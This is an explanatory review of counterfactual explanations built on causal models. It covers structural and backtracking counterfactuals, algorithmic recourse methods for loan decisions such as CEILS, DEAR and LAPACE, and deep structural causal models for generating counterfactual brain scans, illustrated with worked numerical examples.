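# Counterfactual explanations from causal latent representations in deep learning, and their use for explaining models, auditing fairness and improving robustness

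## What a counterfactual question about a learned representation asks

A counterfactual explanation describes what a machine-learning model would have output if some fact behind its input had been different, changing the input too. For example, an applicant refused a loan by a bank's model may ask whether a higher income would have changed the decision. An auditor may ask whether a face classifier, which sorts photographs into categories such as "young" and "old", would still have chosen "old" if the person had not had grey hair. Income is a separate entry in the loan application, so anyone can change it and resubmit the application, but a photograph contains only pixels, none of which represents age or hair colour. To answer such questions about deep-learning models, which process images or text through many layers of artificial neurons, researchers therefore need a representation of the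 input in which age is a quantity they can change. They also need a causal model, because most people go greyer as they age, so a picture of the same person twenty years older should usually show greyer hair. A causal latent representation has coordinates that stand for real factors and a causal model that links them.

Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, in their survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), name interpretability, fairness and robustness as the benefits of building causal models into image generators. Explanations could refer to age or income instead of pixels, and could account for whatever else would have changed. A fairness auditor could compare the decision a person received with the decision the same person would have received as a member of another race or sex, which group averages cannot show. An engineer could generate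 images that differ in only one factor, then use them to find or train away a spurious correlation, meaning a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but does not reflect what makes the label true. These uses all require the causal model to be correct and the generator to produce images consistent with it. Neither is guaranteed, and much of the research consists of checking one or the other.

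### Encoders, decoders and latent coordinates

Many image models contain two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called the latent representation, which is usually far shorter than the list of the image's pixels. Each number in it is a latent coordinate. The decoder turns the list back into an image, and engineers train the two networks together so that the rebuilt image resembles the original.

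In a variational autoencoder, a widely used design of this kind, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over lists instead of a single list. Training raises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the data:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image, z is the latent list and q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution. The expectation E rewards accurate rebuilding of the image. The KL term is a penalty that grows the more the encoder's distribution differs from a simple reference distribution p(z), typically a bell curve. Because of that penalty, lists near those the encoder produces also tend to decode into plausible images, so a researcher can change a coordinate slightly and look at the result.

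This training does not make any one coordinate correspond to age. Komanduri and colleagues divide the field by how researchers obtain coordinates that do correspond to such attributes. In controllable counterfactual generation, researchers start with attributes that people have already labelled and learn how those attributes produce an image. In causal representation learning, they try to recover the attributes and the causal links between them from the data. This can succeed only if the attributes are identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer.

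Suppose someone has done this for portraits and obtained two coordinates, A for age and G for greyness of hair, each on a scale where 0 is the population average. A classifier outputs "old" when A + 2G is at least 4 and "young" otherwise. A real classifier would receive the decoded picture, so this rule stands in for the decoder and classifier together. One person in the data has A = 1 and G = 0.5, so A + 2G is 2 and the output is "young".

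### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. In the notation that von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, take over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, an equation has the form

Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of Vᵢ, and Uᵢ for the noise term. The sign := marks an assignment that runs in one direction. Changing a parent changes Vᵢ, and changing Vᵢ does nothing to its parents. A causal graph displays the same information as arrows from each variable to those it directly affects.

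For the portraits the graph has a single arrow, from A to G, and the equation is

G := 0.8A + U

Age has no cause inside the model, so A equals its own noise term. U covers everything besides age that affects a person's greyness, such as genes or hair dye. Most of the work on images also assumes that the noise terms are independent, which makes the model Markovian and rules out hidden common causes. This strong assumption would fail even here if some of the portraits came from a region whose people are both older and, for genetic reasons, greyer at any age. The noise terms would then be correlated, and the figure of 0.8 would probably be wrong.

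An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and affects only X and the variables downstream of it. Dyeing someone's hair is like do(G = 1.4), which sets greyness to 1.4 whatever the person's age and leaves age unchanged. The intervention do(A = 2) sets age but keeps the equation for G, so greyness changes with age. Komanduri and colleagues also describe soft interventions, which alter a variable's equation without cutting the variable off from its causes. A drug that slows greying would be an example.

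### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorted questions about such a system into three levels, which are the subject of *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020). Association concerns what one observation indicates about another, P(y | x). Intervention concerns what happens if somebody acts, P(y | do(x)). *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates association with what a symptom reveals about a disease, and intervention with whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. A counterfactual concerns a single case whose outcome has already occurred. It is written P(Yₓ = y | X = x′, Y = y′), the probability that Y would have been y under do(X = x), in a case where X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. An example is the probability that a student who missed an A would have earned one with one more hour of study.

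The levels can give three different answers to what sounds like one question. Suppose A and U are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and we want to know age when greyness is 1.4. Among people whose greyness happens to be 1.4, the average age is 0.8 × 1.4 / 1.64, or about 0.68, because grey hair is evidence of age. If a dye sets everyone's greyness to 1.4, the average age remains 0. The person with A = 1 would still have had age 1 if dye had brought their greyness to 1.4.

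In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl states that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or above. Standard machine-learning models can generally handle only questions of association, according to *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). For example, a network trained on millions of portraits learns how often age and grey hair occur together, but someone has to supply the information about whether ageing a person turns their hair grey.

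### Abduction, action, prediction

Pearl's procedure uses an SCM, M, and the observations, e, to answer a counterfactual question in three steps.

1. Abduction: update the distribution of the noise terms, P(U), in the light of the evidence, to get P(U | e).
2. Action: replace the equation for X by X := x, which turns M into a modified model Mₓ.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome from Mₓ, using P(U | e) for the noise.

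For the person in the portrait, abduction gives U = 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.3, which means their hair is somewhat less grey than expected for their age. The action is do(A = 2). Prediction then gives G = 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.3 and a score of 2 + 2.6 = 4.6, so the classifier would have output "old". Raising A to 2 but leaving G at 0.5 would give a score of 3 and lead to the wrong conclusion that the classifier would still have output "young".

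The noise term makes the answer specific to this person. Under do(A = 2), the population's average greyness is 1.6, which corresponds to a score of 5.2. This person's hair is slightly less grey than average for their age at A = 1, and it remains so at A = 2. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives the usual name for counterfactuals that a causal model's equations define in this way.

In the toy model abduction is a subtraction, but for images an encoder performs it. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate generative network for each equation. For the image, an encoder maps the image and its causes to the noise, and a decoder maps the noise and the (possibly changed) causes to an image. The paper treats the decoder as the exact inverse of the encoder, which is an approximation. A counterfactual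 face will lack whatever the encoder fails to capture about the original face.

Two objections would remain even without approximation error. The first is that nobody can observe the same person at A = 1 and at A = 2 in the same photograph, so no measurement can directly check the value 4.6. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that some people consider statements of this kind unscientific for that reason, and cite the statistician Philip Dawid. The second objection concerns the direction of the arrow between age and greyness. With the bell curves assumed above, a model in which greyness comes first and A := 0.49G plus noise fits the portraits exactly as well as the original. In that model age has no effect on hair, so do(A = 2) leaves G at 0.5 and the classifier's output stays "young". Reversing the arrow therefore changes the verdict, and no number of portraits could show which direction is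 right. Common knowledge settles the direction for age and hair, but it helps less with a pair like income and education, or two findings on the same X-ray.

### The nearest input with a different output

Most papers on explainable AI use "counterfactual explanation" in a different sense, which goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted explanations that a company could give to the subject of an automated decision without disclosing, or even understanding, how its model works. Their standard example is an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. They argue that such a statement can help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

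By their definition, an explanation of this kind names some variables, gives other values for them, and reports the score that the model would then have returned with all other variables constant. The ideal explanation changes as little as possible. To find it, Wachter and colleagues keep the model f as it is and search for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

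where y′ is the desired output and d a distance from the original input x. In practice they raise λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, call the result a contrastive explanation, to keep it apart from counterfactuals in the causal sense, and the term is worth adopting.

For the portrait, the search runs over pairs (A, G) with A + 2G = 4. If d is the squared distance, the nearest such pair to (1, 0.5) is A = 1.4, G = 1.3. The search treats the two coordinates as independent. If this person had reached A = 1.4, the causal equation would have given G = 0.82 and a score of 3.04, below the 4 needed for "old". The result also depends on the choice of d. If d is the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest pair keeps age unchanged and raises G to 1.5.

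Wachter and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance-exam score. When they used the squared distance on raw values and restricted race to Black or white, one student's explanation included an earlier grade average of −1.6. They preferred a sum of absolute changes, each divided by how much the feature typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation), which tends to change few features at a time. With this distance, the explanations for the five students they list all changed the exam score, and those for the two Black students also changed race to white. The predictions for those two evidently depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it includes only some of the facts on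 which the decision depended.

They left causal models out on purpose, partly because people can use an explanation to check their own records for mistakes, and a typing error in the income field does not alter the savings field. They also considered it extremely difficult to build an accurate causal model of, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, let alone explain one to a layperson. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review by Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), found that the main algorithms that followed lack a causal foundation and that their explanations reflect spurious correlations instead of cause and effect. This criticism seems to confuse claims about the model with claims about the person. The statement that f outputs "old" at (1.4, 1.3) correctly describes the effect of an input on f, and it requires no causal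 model of people. It becomes misleading when someone reads it as a statement about what would have happened to the person.

Images raise a further difficulty because searching pixels for the nearest input with a different output is the same procedure that researchers use to fool image classifiers. It finds a change too faint to see that moves the image into another class. The altered image is close to the original but slightly outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues therefore concluded that contrastive explanations would not be reliable for images until researchers could better characterise that range. One response is to search latent coordinates instead of pixels and decode the result.

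### Keeping the laws and changing the starting point

Philosophers had faced this problem long before. If a system's laws and starting conditions determine everything that happens, something could have gone differently only if a law had failed or the starting conditions had been different. David Lewis chose the failed law, a "small miracle" just before the event in question. Pearl's intervention is a precise version of that choice, since it overrides one equation and keeps every noise term. A backtracking counterfactual instead changes the noise terms and keeps every equation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the first general definition of backtracking counterfactuals within SCMs.

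A firing squad example illustrates the difference between the interventional and backtracking readings of a counterfactual. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, riflemen A and B shoot, and the prisoner dies. Suppose A had not shot. On the interventional reading, something stops only A, perhaps a jammed rifle. The captain still signals, B still shoots, and the prisoner still dies. On the backtracking reading, everyone behaves as the equations prescribe, so the court must not have given the order, and the prisoner lives.

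Usually many different starting conditions would do. The definition therefore needs an extra ingredient, a distribution P(U′ | U) that rates how close each alternative set of noise values U′ is to the actual set U. The steps run parallel to Pearl's:

1. Find the joint distribution of U and U′ given both the facts and the supposition.
2. Sum over U, which leaves a distribution for U′ alone.
3. Run the unchanged equations on U′.

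Data do not determine P(U′ | U). The modeller chooses it.

"What would most likely have been different had the classifier output 'old'?" is a backtracking question. In the portrait model the noise terms are A itself and U, and the score written in these terms is 2.6A + 2U, because each unit of age adds 0.8 units of greyness. If equal changes in A and U count as equal distances, the nearest solution has A at about 1.48 and U at about 0.07, which puts G at about 1.26. More of the change is in age than in the contrastive solution, because a unit of age adds 2.6 points to the score under the causal equation but only one point in the contrastive search. A modeller who regards a person's U as nearly fixed, since genes do not change, would put all of the change into age and get A = 1.77 and G = 1.12.

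| Question about the person | A | G | U (= G − 0.8A) | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 2 | young |
| Structural counterfactual, do(A = 2) | 2 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 4.6 | old |
| A raised to 2, G frozen | 2 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 3 | young |
| Nearest contrastive change | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.18 | 4 | old |
| Nearest backtracking change | 1.48 | 1.26 | 0.07 | 4 | old |

Holding G fixed while age rises changes the value in the U column. This describes a different person from the one in the photograph, one whose hair is far less grey than their age predicts.

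Structural and backtracking counterfactuals agree when the supposition concerns a variable without causes in the model, such as A. They differ for variables further down the graph. Suppose the person's greyness had been 1.4. Under do(G = 1.4), age stays at 1, the score is 3.8 and the output is "young". The backtracking counterfactual instead treats the greyness as something observed. With equal weights, the nearest explanation also makes the person older, at A = 1.44, so the score is 4.24 and the output is "old". Kladny and colleagues showed the same difference in images of handwritten digits, where stroke thickness influences brightness. When they asked for a brighter digit, the interventional method brightened the stroke without changing its thickness, which produced digits unlike any in the data. Their backtracking method made the stroke both brighter and thicker.

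The right reading depends on what the person asking wants to know. For the effects of an action, such as earning more before applying again, von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that interventions are the proper tool. For diagnosis, or working out what must have been different, they recommend backtracking. Psychological experiments they review suggest that people make a similar distinction, with most backtracking more readily when a question concerns the causes of the supposed event and seldom when it concerns the effects. The two readings are not sharply separated. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that holding more and more variables fixed leads gradually from allowing backtracking to forbidding it.

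Von Kügelgen and colleagues also expect backtracking counterfactuals to be easier to learn from data, because the answers depend only on how the noise terms map to the final values of all the variables, and not on which variable influences which. This advantage is limited, because the noise terms are unobserved and a modeller has to assume a graph to infer them. When Kladny and colleagues trained their digit model with the arrow between thickness and brightness reversed, its answers about a thicker digit varied with the choice of distance, which they did not do under the correct graph. Backtracking also cannot answer some questions. If one variable always equals another, for example, only an intervention can make them differ, because no change in the noise will.

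### The label, the prediction and the inside of the classifier

The discussion so far has concerned the classifier's output, Ŷ, which is a different variable from the true label, Y. If "old" truly means A of at least 1.5, then dyeing the person's hair to G = 1.6 raises the score to 4.2 and changes Ŷ to "old", while Y remains "young". Auditors want to find such discrepancies, but an analysis that uses one symbol for both variables hides them. Y and Ŷ also have different positions in the causal graph. Bjøru and colleagues stress that the input always causes the prediction, whereas it rarely makes sense to treat a photograph as a cause of the true attribute. Age affects the face, which affects the photograph. Kladny and colleagues show that their method reduces to contrastive explanation when it models only the relation from input to Ŷ and measures distance between latent representations. To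 answer questions about Y, they need the equations for the real-world process that produced the input.

Bjøru and colleagues lay out the full chain as a single causal model. Noise terms u produce concepts z, such as age and greyness. A mapping α produces the input from the concepts and from everything they leave out, x = α(z, w), where w might include the pose and the background. The classifier h produces the prediction:

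ŷ = h(α(z, w))

To answer a counterfactual query about the world, we change a concept and let the change spread to the other concepts through the causal model, keeping u and w fixed. We then generate a new input and run the unchanged classifier on it.

A researcher can also leave the photograph as it is and intervene inside the classifier. Suppose that the network has one internal unit whose value tracks age and another that tracks greyness, and that it adds the first to twice the second. Setting the age unit to 2 while the network processes the original photograph leaves the greyness unit at 0.5, because the network computes greyness from the pixels, not from the age unit. The score is 3, which is correct for this intervention, although it was a mistake as an account of the person at A = 2. The causal model is now the network's own computation, and anyone with access to the weights can read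 off its equations, so the direction of the arrows is not in doubt. It is less certain whether the unit represents age or only something that usually goes with it. Researchers test this with interchange interventions, among other methods, which copy the internal state that one input produces into the processing of another. An auditor who wants to know how the classifier would have treated an older version of this person needs the 4.6, while an engineer who wants to know how much the age unit alone contributes to the output needs the 3.

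## A refused loan: advice that respects cause and effect

A loan application is the easiest case because its features already have their own columns in a table. A refused applicant may want to contest the decision or know how to get a different one.

The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025) deals with the right to contest. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The company cited trade secrets and declined to disclose more than it already had. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither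 is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

Such a statement is a contrastive explanation, although the Court did not require one and left the decision to the Austrian judges. A company that wants to protect its trade secrets must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case. The Court said the explanation is mainly meant to let people state their view and contest the decision. An explanation can do this without a causal model of the applicant's life, but advising the applicant on what to do next requires one.

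### Why the nearest profile can be bad advice

Algorithmic recourse means telling a person what to do to get a different decision from a model. Much of the early work found the profile closest to the applicant's that the model would accept, and offered the differences as advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that this assumes the applicant can change each feature without affecting the others.

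Their example is an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The bank grants the loan if salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000, and this applicant's total is $200,000. If one point of effort adds either $4,000 to salary or $1,000 to savings, the applicant could reach the threshold by saving $5,000 more, which takes 5 points, or by earning $25,000 more, which takes 6.25. An ordinary search therefore recommends saving another $5,000.

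But people in this example save 30% of their salary:

savings := 0.3 × salary + U

A $10,000 raise would also increase savings by $3,000. The resulting salary of $85,000 and savings of $28,000 score exactly $225,000, at a cost of 2.5 points. The ordinary search missed this option because it held savings at $25,000 while varying salary.

Ignoring effects between features can also make advice useless. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team that wants a better rice harvest and is advised to plant at a higher altitude. But the air cools by about 1 °C for every 100 metres of ascent, so the predicted harvest might not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the recommended features generally produces the recommended profile if, and only if, those features have no effects on others. The advice to save $5,000 meets this condition, but the advice to move uphill doesn't, because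 altitude affects temperature.

Their alternative is to search over actions instead of profiles:

minimise cost(A) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

Here h is the bank's model, x is the applicant's current profile, and x_A is the structural counterfactual, the profile that the same person would have after taking the actions A. The search may act on features that the applicant can change directly, such as savings. Other features, such as a credit score, change only when something else does, and a few, such as birthplace, cannot change at all. Karimi and colleagues also distinguish actions that override a feature's usual causes from actions that add to them. Someone who borrows $5,000 from their family will normally go on saving out of their salary, so the $5,000 is added to the savings that the equation gives.

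They tested the approach on a German dataset of credit customers, using equations fitted by linear regression. The model classified a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 as a risk. The advice from the ordinary search was to wait six years, while the advice from the causal search was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which took 42% less effort by their measure. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort than causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

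Karimi and colleagues prove that, if the causal model is correct, the set of actions that takes the least effort never takes more than an ordinary recommendation that also works. The experiment could therefore show only how much effort was saved. It calculated these figures with the same fitted equations that had produced the advice, and nobody followed the advice and applied again.

### Searching among the residuals

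Karimi and colleagues need the structural equations in a form that their optimiser can use. *Counterfactual Explanations as Interventions in Latent Space* (Crupi, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with equations learned from data. Its method, CEILS, works with any existing program for contrastive explanations. CEILS starts from a causal graph, which experts have to supply or at least check.

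1. For each feature with causes in the graph, train a regression model that predicts it from those causes.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual value. The residual is an estimate of the noise term. A feature without causes is its own residual.
3. Put the regression models in front of the bank's classifier, so that the combined model takes residuals as its input, rebuilds the features and returns a decision.
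4. Run the ordinary search on the combined model. It returns the nearest set of residuals that gets a different decision.
5. Rebuild the features from the new residuals.

The residuals form a very simple causal latent representation, with subtraction as the encoder and the causal equations as the decoder. For the applicant above, the residual for savings is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500. In terms of the residuals, the bank's score is

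2.5 × salary + 5 × U

because each extra dollar of salary also brings 30 cents of savings, which count five times. The score has to rise by $25,000. Raising salary by $10,000 achieves this for 2.5 points and raising U by $5,000 achieves it for 5, so CEILS recommends the raise.

The method returns both an action, which is the change in the residuals, and the resulting profile. For each feature v,

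change in v = change that follows from its causes + action on v

For savings this is $3,000 + $0, so savings are higher in the new profile even though the applicant does nothing about them. Under the saving habit above, a raise of $25,000 would take savings to $32,500. To match the ordinary suggested profile, with an income of $100,000 and savings of $25,000, the applicant would have to get the raise and then get rid of $7,500.

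| Advice | Action on salary | Action on savings | Resulting profile | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | none | +$5,000 | $75,000 and $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Ordinary search, salary only | +$25,000 | −$7,500 | $100,000 and $25,000 | $225,000 |
| CEILS | +$10,000 | none | $85,000 and $28,000 | $225,000 |

CEILS changes the noise terms and keeps every equation, so mathematically it computes a nearest backtracking counterfactual. But Crupi and colleagues can interpret the result as an action because they assume that each noise term is added to its equation, so adding $5,000 to the noise term for savings has the same effect as depositing $5,000.

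The cheaper advice, to earn $10,000 more, is also riskier because it depends on the applicant's saving rate. If this applicant saved only 10% of the raise, savings would grow by $1,000 and the score would be $215,000, so the bank would refuse again. Depositing $5,000 would still work whatever the saving rate.

### What CEILS gained and where it failed

Crupi and colleagues compared CEILS with the search program they had built it on, using four datasets. One was artificial, and the others were the German credit data, a dataset on proteins in immune cells, and 220,304 loan applications from a private source. They ran the comparison twice on the artificial and private datasets, first allowing direct action on the most influential feature and then forbidding it. In the loan applications, that feature was the applicant's credit rating.

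An answer is valid if the new profile gets a different decision. It is feasible if the action respects the stated limits, such as age only increasing. Cost is the total size of the action after rescaling the features. For the ordinary search, Crupi and colleagues worked out afterwards which action would lead to its profile under the fitted equations. The costs below are medians over the cases where both methods found a valid answer. Each cell gives the ordinary search first and CEILS second.

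| Data | Valid | Feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, direct action allowed | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 0.64 / 0.73 |
| Artificial, direct action forbidden | 63.1% / 99.5% | 0% / 100% | 2.93 / 0.83 |
| German credit | 70% / 77% | 100% / 100% | 2.89 / 2.87 |
| Immune-cell proteins | 37.5% / 22.5% | 0% / 100% | 3.93 / 2.50 |
| Private loans, action on rating allowed | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 1.36 / 1.26 |
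| Private loans, action on rating forbidden | 21.8% / 81.6% | 6% / 100% | 2.51 / 1.35 |

CEILS helps most when an important feature can change only through its causes. The ordinary search has to freeze such a feature, whereas CEILS freezes only its residual. In the artificial data, the true score is 3X₂ − X₁, and X₂ equals X₁ plus noise. With X₂ frozen, lowering X₁ appears to raise the score. In one case the ordinary search lowered X₁ by 0.266, while CEILS raised it. Lowering X₁ would have lowered X₂ by the same amount, so the score would have dropped by about 0.53.

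CEILS brought almost no gain on the German data, and Crupi and colleagues attribute this to the weak effect of age on the amount and duration of the loan. On the protein data, the constraints made valid answers harder to find. CEILS found 18 in 80 attempts, while the ordinary search found 30.

CEILS gets perfect feasibility scores because it searches only among actions that the constraints allow, so the scores are only as reliable as those constraints. For one refused applicant, aged 30, the ordinary search proposed raising income from 56,700 to 3.7 million. CEILS proposed a larger loan and an increase in "seniority", the time the applicant had been with the bank, from 0 to 5.4, which would improve the credit rating, but it left the applicant's age at 30. The metric counted this advice as feasible, although Crupi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can become a longer-standing customer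 without getting older, and that they had treated seniority as something an applicant could change directly.

CEILS also requires a complete graph without hidden common causes, which Crupi and colleagues call "virtually impossible" to validate. This is a serious limitation because CEILS's advantage over an ordinary search comes entirely from the graph.

### Direct and indirect effects without a causal graph

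Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci (2022), in *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making*, try to take account of links between features without a causal graph. Their method, DEAR, splits the description of an applicant into a feature s that the applicant will change directly and a latent remainder v. A decoder g(v, s) rebuilds the whole application from the two. The search changes s and keeps v fixed, and the decoder supplies new values for the other features. The change in s is the direct effect, and the changes in the other features are the indirect effect. For a change of size d in a single feature, the squared distance between the old and new profiles is approximately

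d² + d²‖J‖²

where J lists how fast each of the other features moves when s moves. The first term is the direct cost and the second the indirect cost. The formula holds if v contains no information about s. If it does, changing s would also mean changing v, and the cost estimate would be too high. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that discourages the decoder from letting the effect of s depend on v.

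With salary as s, this gives the same answer as CEILS for the applicant above, a direct change of $10,000 and an indirect change of $3,000. With savings as s, it gives the wrong answer. In Karimi and colleagues' simulated data, each extra $1,000 of savings goes with about $3,100 of extra salary, because well-paid people save more. A decoder that reproduced this pattern would imply that depositing $3,080 is enough, because salary would also rise by $9,600. An applicant who tried it would still earn $75,000 and score about $215,400.

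An example from Pawelczyk and colleagues has the same problem. For a 45-year-old in a census income dataset, DEAR directly reduced the person's capital loss from 60 to 41. The decoder then raised weekly working hours from 0 to 24 and moved the person into a specialised occupation, although smaller investment losses do not cause someone to get a job. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn against mistaking the output for causal recourse.

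DEAR found a profile with a different prediction for essentially everyone in three datasets, on income, reoffending and credit, with two classifiers each. Methods that search the whole latent space sometimes succeeded less often. REVISE, for example, succeeded for only 35% of people on the income data with logistic regression. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that such searches get stuck because the region of realistic data can end before the classifier's decision changes. The median size of the changes DEAR proposed was up to about half that of the latent-space methods. But success here means only that the classifier accepts the decoded profile, which is no evidence that acting on s would produce that profile.

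Pawelczyk and colleagues also describe a problem that causal methods share. A person can earn more through a promotion, which adds to their time with the same employer, or by moving to a new employer, which resets it. A lender may reward one and penalise the other, even though the change in income is the same. A model whose only action is "raise income" cannot distinguish them.

### Advice that survives a small change

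Even correct advice can go out of date if the bank retrains its model while the applicant is saving. Every recommendation in the first table leaves the applicant exactly on the bank's current threshold, so if the threshold rises to $230,000, the applicant will still be refused after following the advice.

An explanation is robust to model changes if the profile it proposes still gets the desired decision from the updated model. It is robust to input changes if nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. Model robustness is different and means that the model's predictions stay correct when the data change. A classifier can be robust in this sense even if two similar applicants get completely different explanations.

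Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, aim for both kinds of robust explanation. They train a variational autoencoder in which each class that the classifier can predict has its own clusters in the latent space, five per class in their main experiments. The centre of a cluster decodes into a prototype, a typical member of the class. Their method, LAPACE, encodes the applicant as z and moves in a straight line to each centre c of the desired class:

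z_τ = (1 − τ)z + τc, with τ rising from 0 to 1

It decodes the points on the way and runs the classifier on each. The applicant can choose an early point, which is close to their present situation, or a later one, which is further from it but more typical of people who get the desired decision.

Jiang and colleagues tested LAPACE on data about home-equity credit, wine quality, income and reoffending, with a random forest and a neural network for each. To measure robustness to model changes, they retrained each classifier 20 times on different selections of the data. The prototypes at the ends of the paths kept the desired prediction every time. The first points at which the prediction changed were less robust, as expected so close to the boundary. To measure robustness to input changes, they added small amounts of noise to each input and found that the prototypes did not change.

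This last result follows from the design, because the prototypes depend only on the desired class. Every refused applicant gets the same five, so the results are stable but lack the personal detail that makes a counterfactual useful to an individual. LAPACE's profiles were the most realistic in the comparison, judged by how densely real data surrounded them, but two methods that use real examples from the training data stayed closer to the original input.

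The researchers also imposed five randomly chosen constraints, such as a permitted range for a feature, on each input in the credit and wine data. LAPACE found at least one valid profile that satisfied all five for every input, while two versions of an older path-based method did so for 74% to 100% of inputs. LAPACE did equally well when the researchers simply overwrote the offending values after decoding, so the test showed no benefit from the correction step they had designed for constraints. Overwriting also changes some values while leaving the others alone, which is the mistake that Karimi and colleagues criticised.

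LAPACE uses no causal graph, and Jiang and colleagues leave causal constraints to future work. A path may pass through profiles with a higher salary and larger savings, but the applicant cannot tell from it whether to ask for a raise, deposit money or do both.

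## Brain scans: generating the image that would have been

A researcher studying dementia might ask what a person's brain scan would have looked like if their brain had been smaller. The answer has to be an image that still shows the same person. In a loan application, the residual for savings is one number, which can be found by subtraction. A single slice of a brain scan has tens of thousands of pixels, and much of what distinguishes one person's scan from another's, such as the folding of the cortex, is not recorded as a variable. Generating the new scan takes a causal model of a few measured attributes and a generator that redraws the scan to match the new values of those attributes.

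### One scan with a smaller brain

*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal graph with five attributes and an image. Age, sex and genotype (whether the person carries ApoE-ε4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease) have no causes in the graph, and all three affect brain volume. Brain volume and age affect the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at the centre of the brain. The space inside the skull is fixed, so a smaller brain leaves room for larger ventricles. The image depends on the five attributes and on a noise term for everything else, including the cortical folds, the depth of the slice and the scanner.

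Suppose that the equation for the ventricles, with volumes in cubic centimetres and invented coefficients, is

ventricles := 90 + 0.8 × age − 0.1 × brain + U

A 70-year-old has a brain volume of 1,000 and a ventricle volume of 40. Without U, the equation gives a ventricle volume of 46, so abduction yields U = −6. The action, do(brain = 900), sets brain volume to 900. Age, sex and genotype keep their values because brain volume does not affect them. Prediction then gives a ventricle volume of 90 + 56 − 90 − 6 = 50, so the new scan should show a smaller brain with ventricles a quarter larger than before.

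Making the person ten years older would change more. If brain volume falls by 4 a year, it would be 960 at age 80. The ventricles would grow by 8 because of age and by another 4 because of the lost brain volume.

| | Observed | do(brain = 900) | do(age = 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and genotype | as recorded | same | same |
| Age | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Brain volume | 1,000 | 900 | 960 |
| Ventricular volume | 40 | 50 | 52 |

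Shrinking the brain but leaving the ventricles at 40 would be the same mistake as ageing a face without greying the hair.

Even with the right graph, data alone do not determine these numbers. Suppose the noise is symmetric around zero, and the true equation subtracts U instead of adding it whenever the brain is smaller than 950. This equation fits any collection of scans as well as the original one, but it gives 62 for this person's ventricles. Researchers rule out such equations by assuming that a higher noise value always means larger ventricles, whatever the other attributes are. The image's noise term has thousands of dimensions, so "higher" has no obvious meaning for it. Proofs that an image has a unique counterfactual need further conditions on the generator's training.

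### Flows for the attributes, an autoencoder for the image

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) showed how to carry out all three steps with neural networks. A deep structural causal model is an SCM whose equations are neural networks. The paper's model used one type of network for the attributes and another for the image.

Each attribute gets a normalising flow, a chain of invertible functions that turns simple noise, such as a bell curve, into the distribution of the attribute given its causes:

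x = f(ε; pa), and therefore ε = f⁻¹(x; pa)

Here ε is the noise and pa the values of the causes. Abduction is exact, because it only runs the chain backwards. So is the probability that training maximises, which depends on how likely the noise is and how much f stretches it:

p(x | pa) = p(ε) / |det ∇f(ε; pa)|

The ventricle equation above is a simple flow that only shifts the noise. A longer chain can also reshape it, for instance to model ventricle size varying more among older people.

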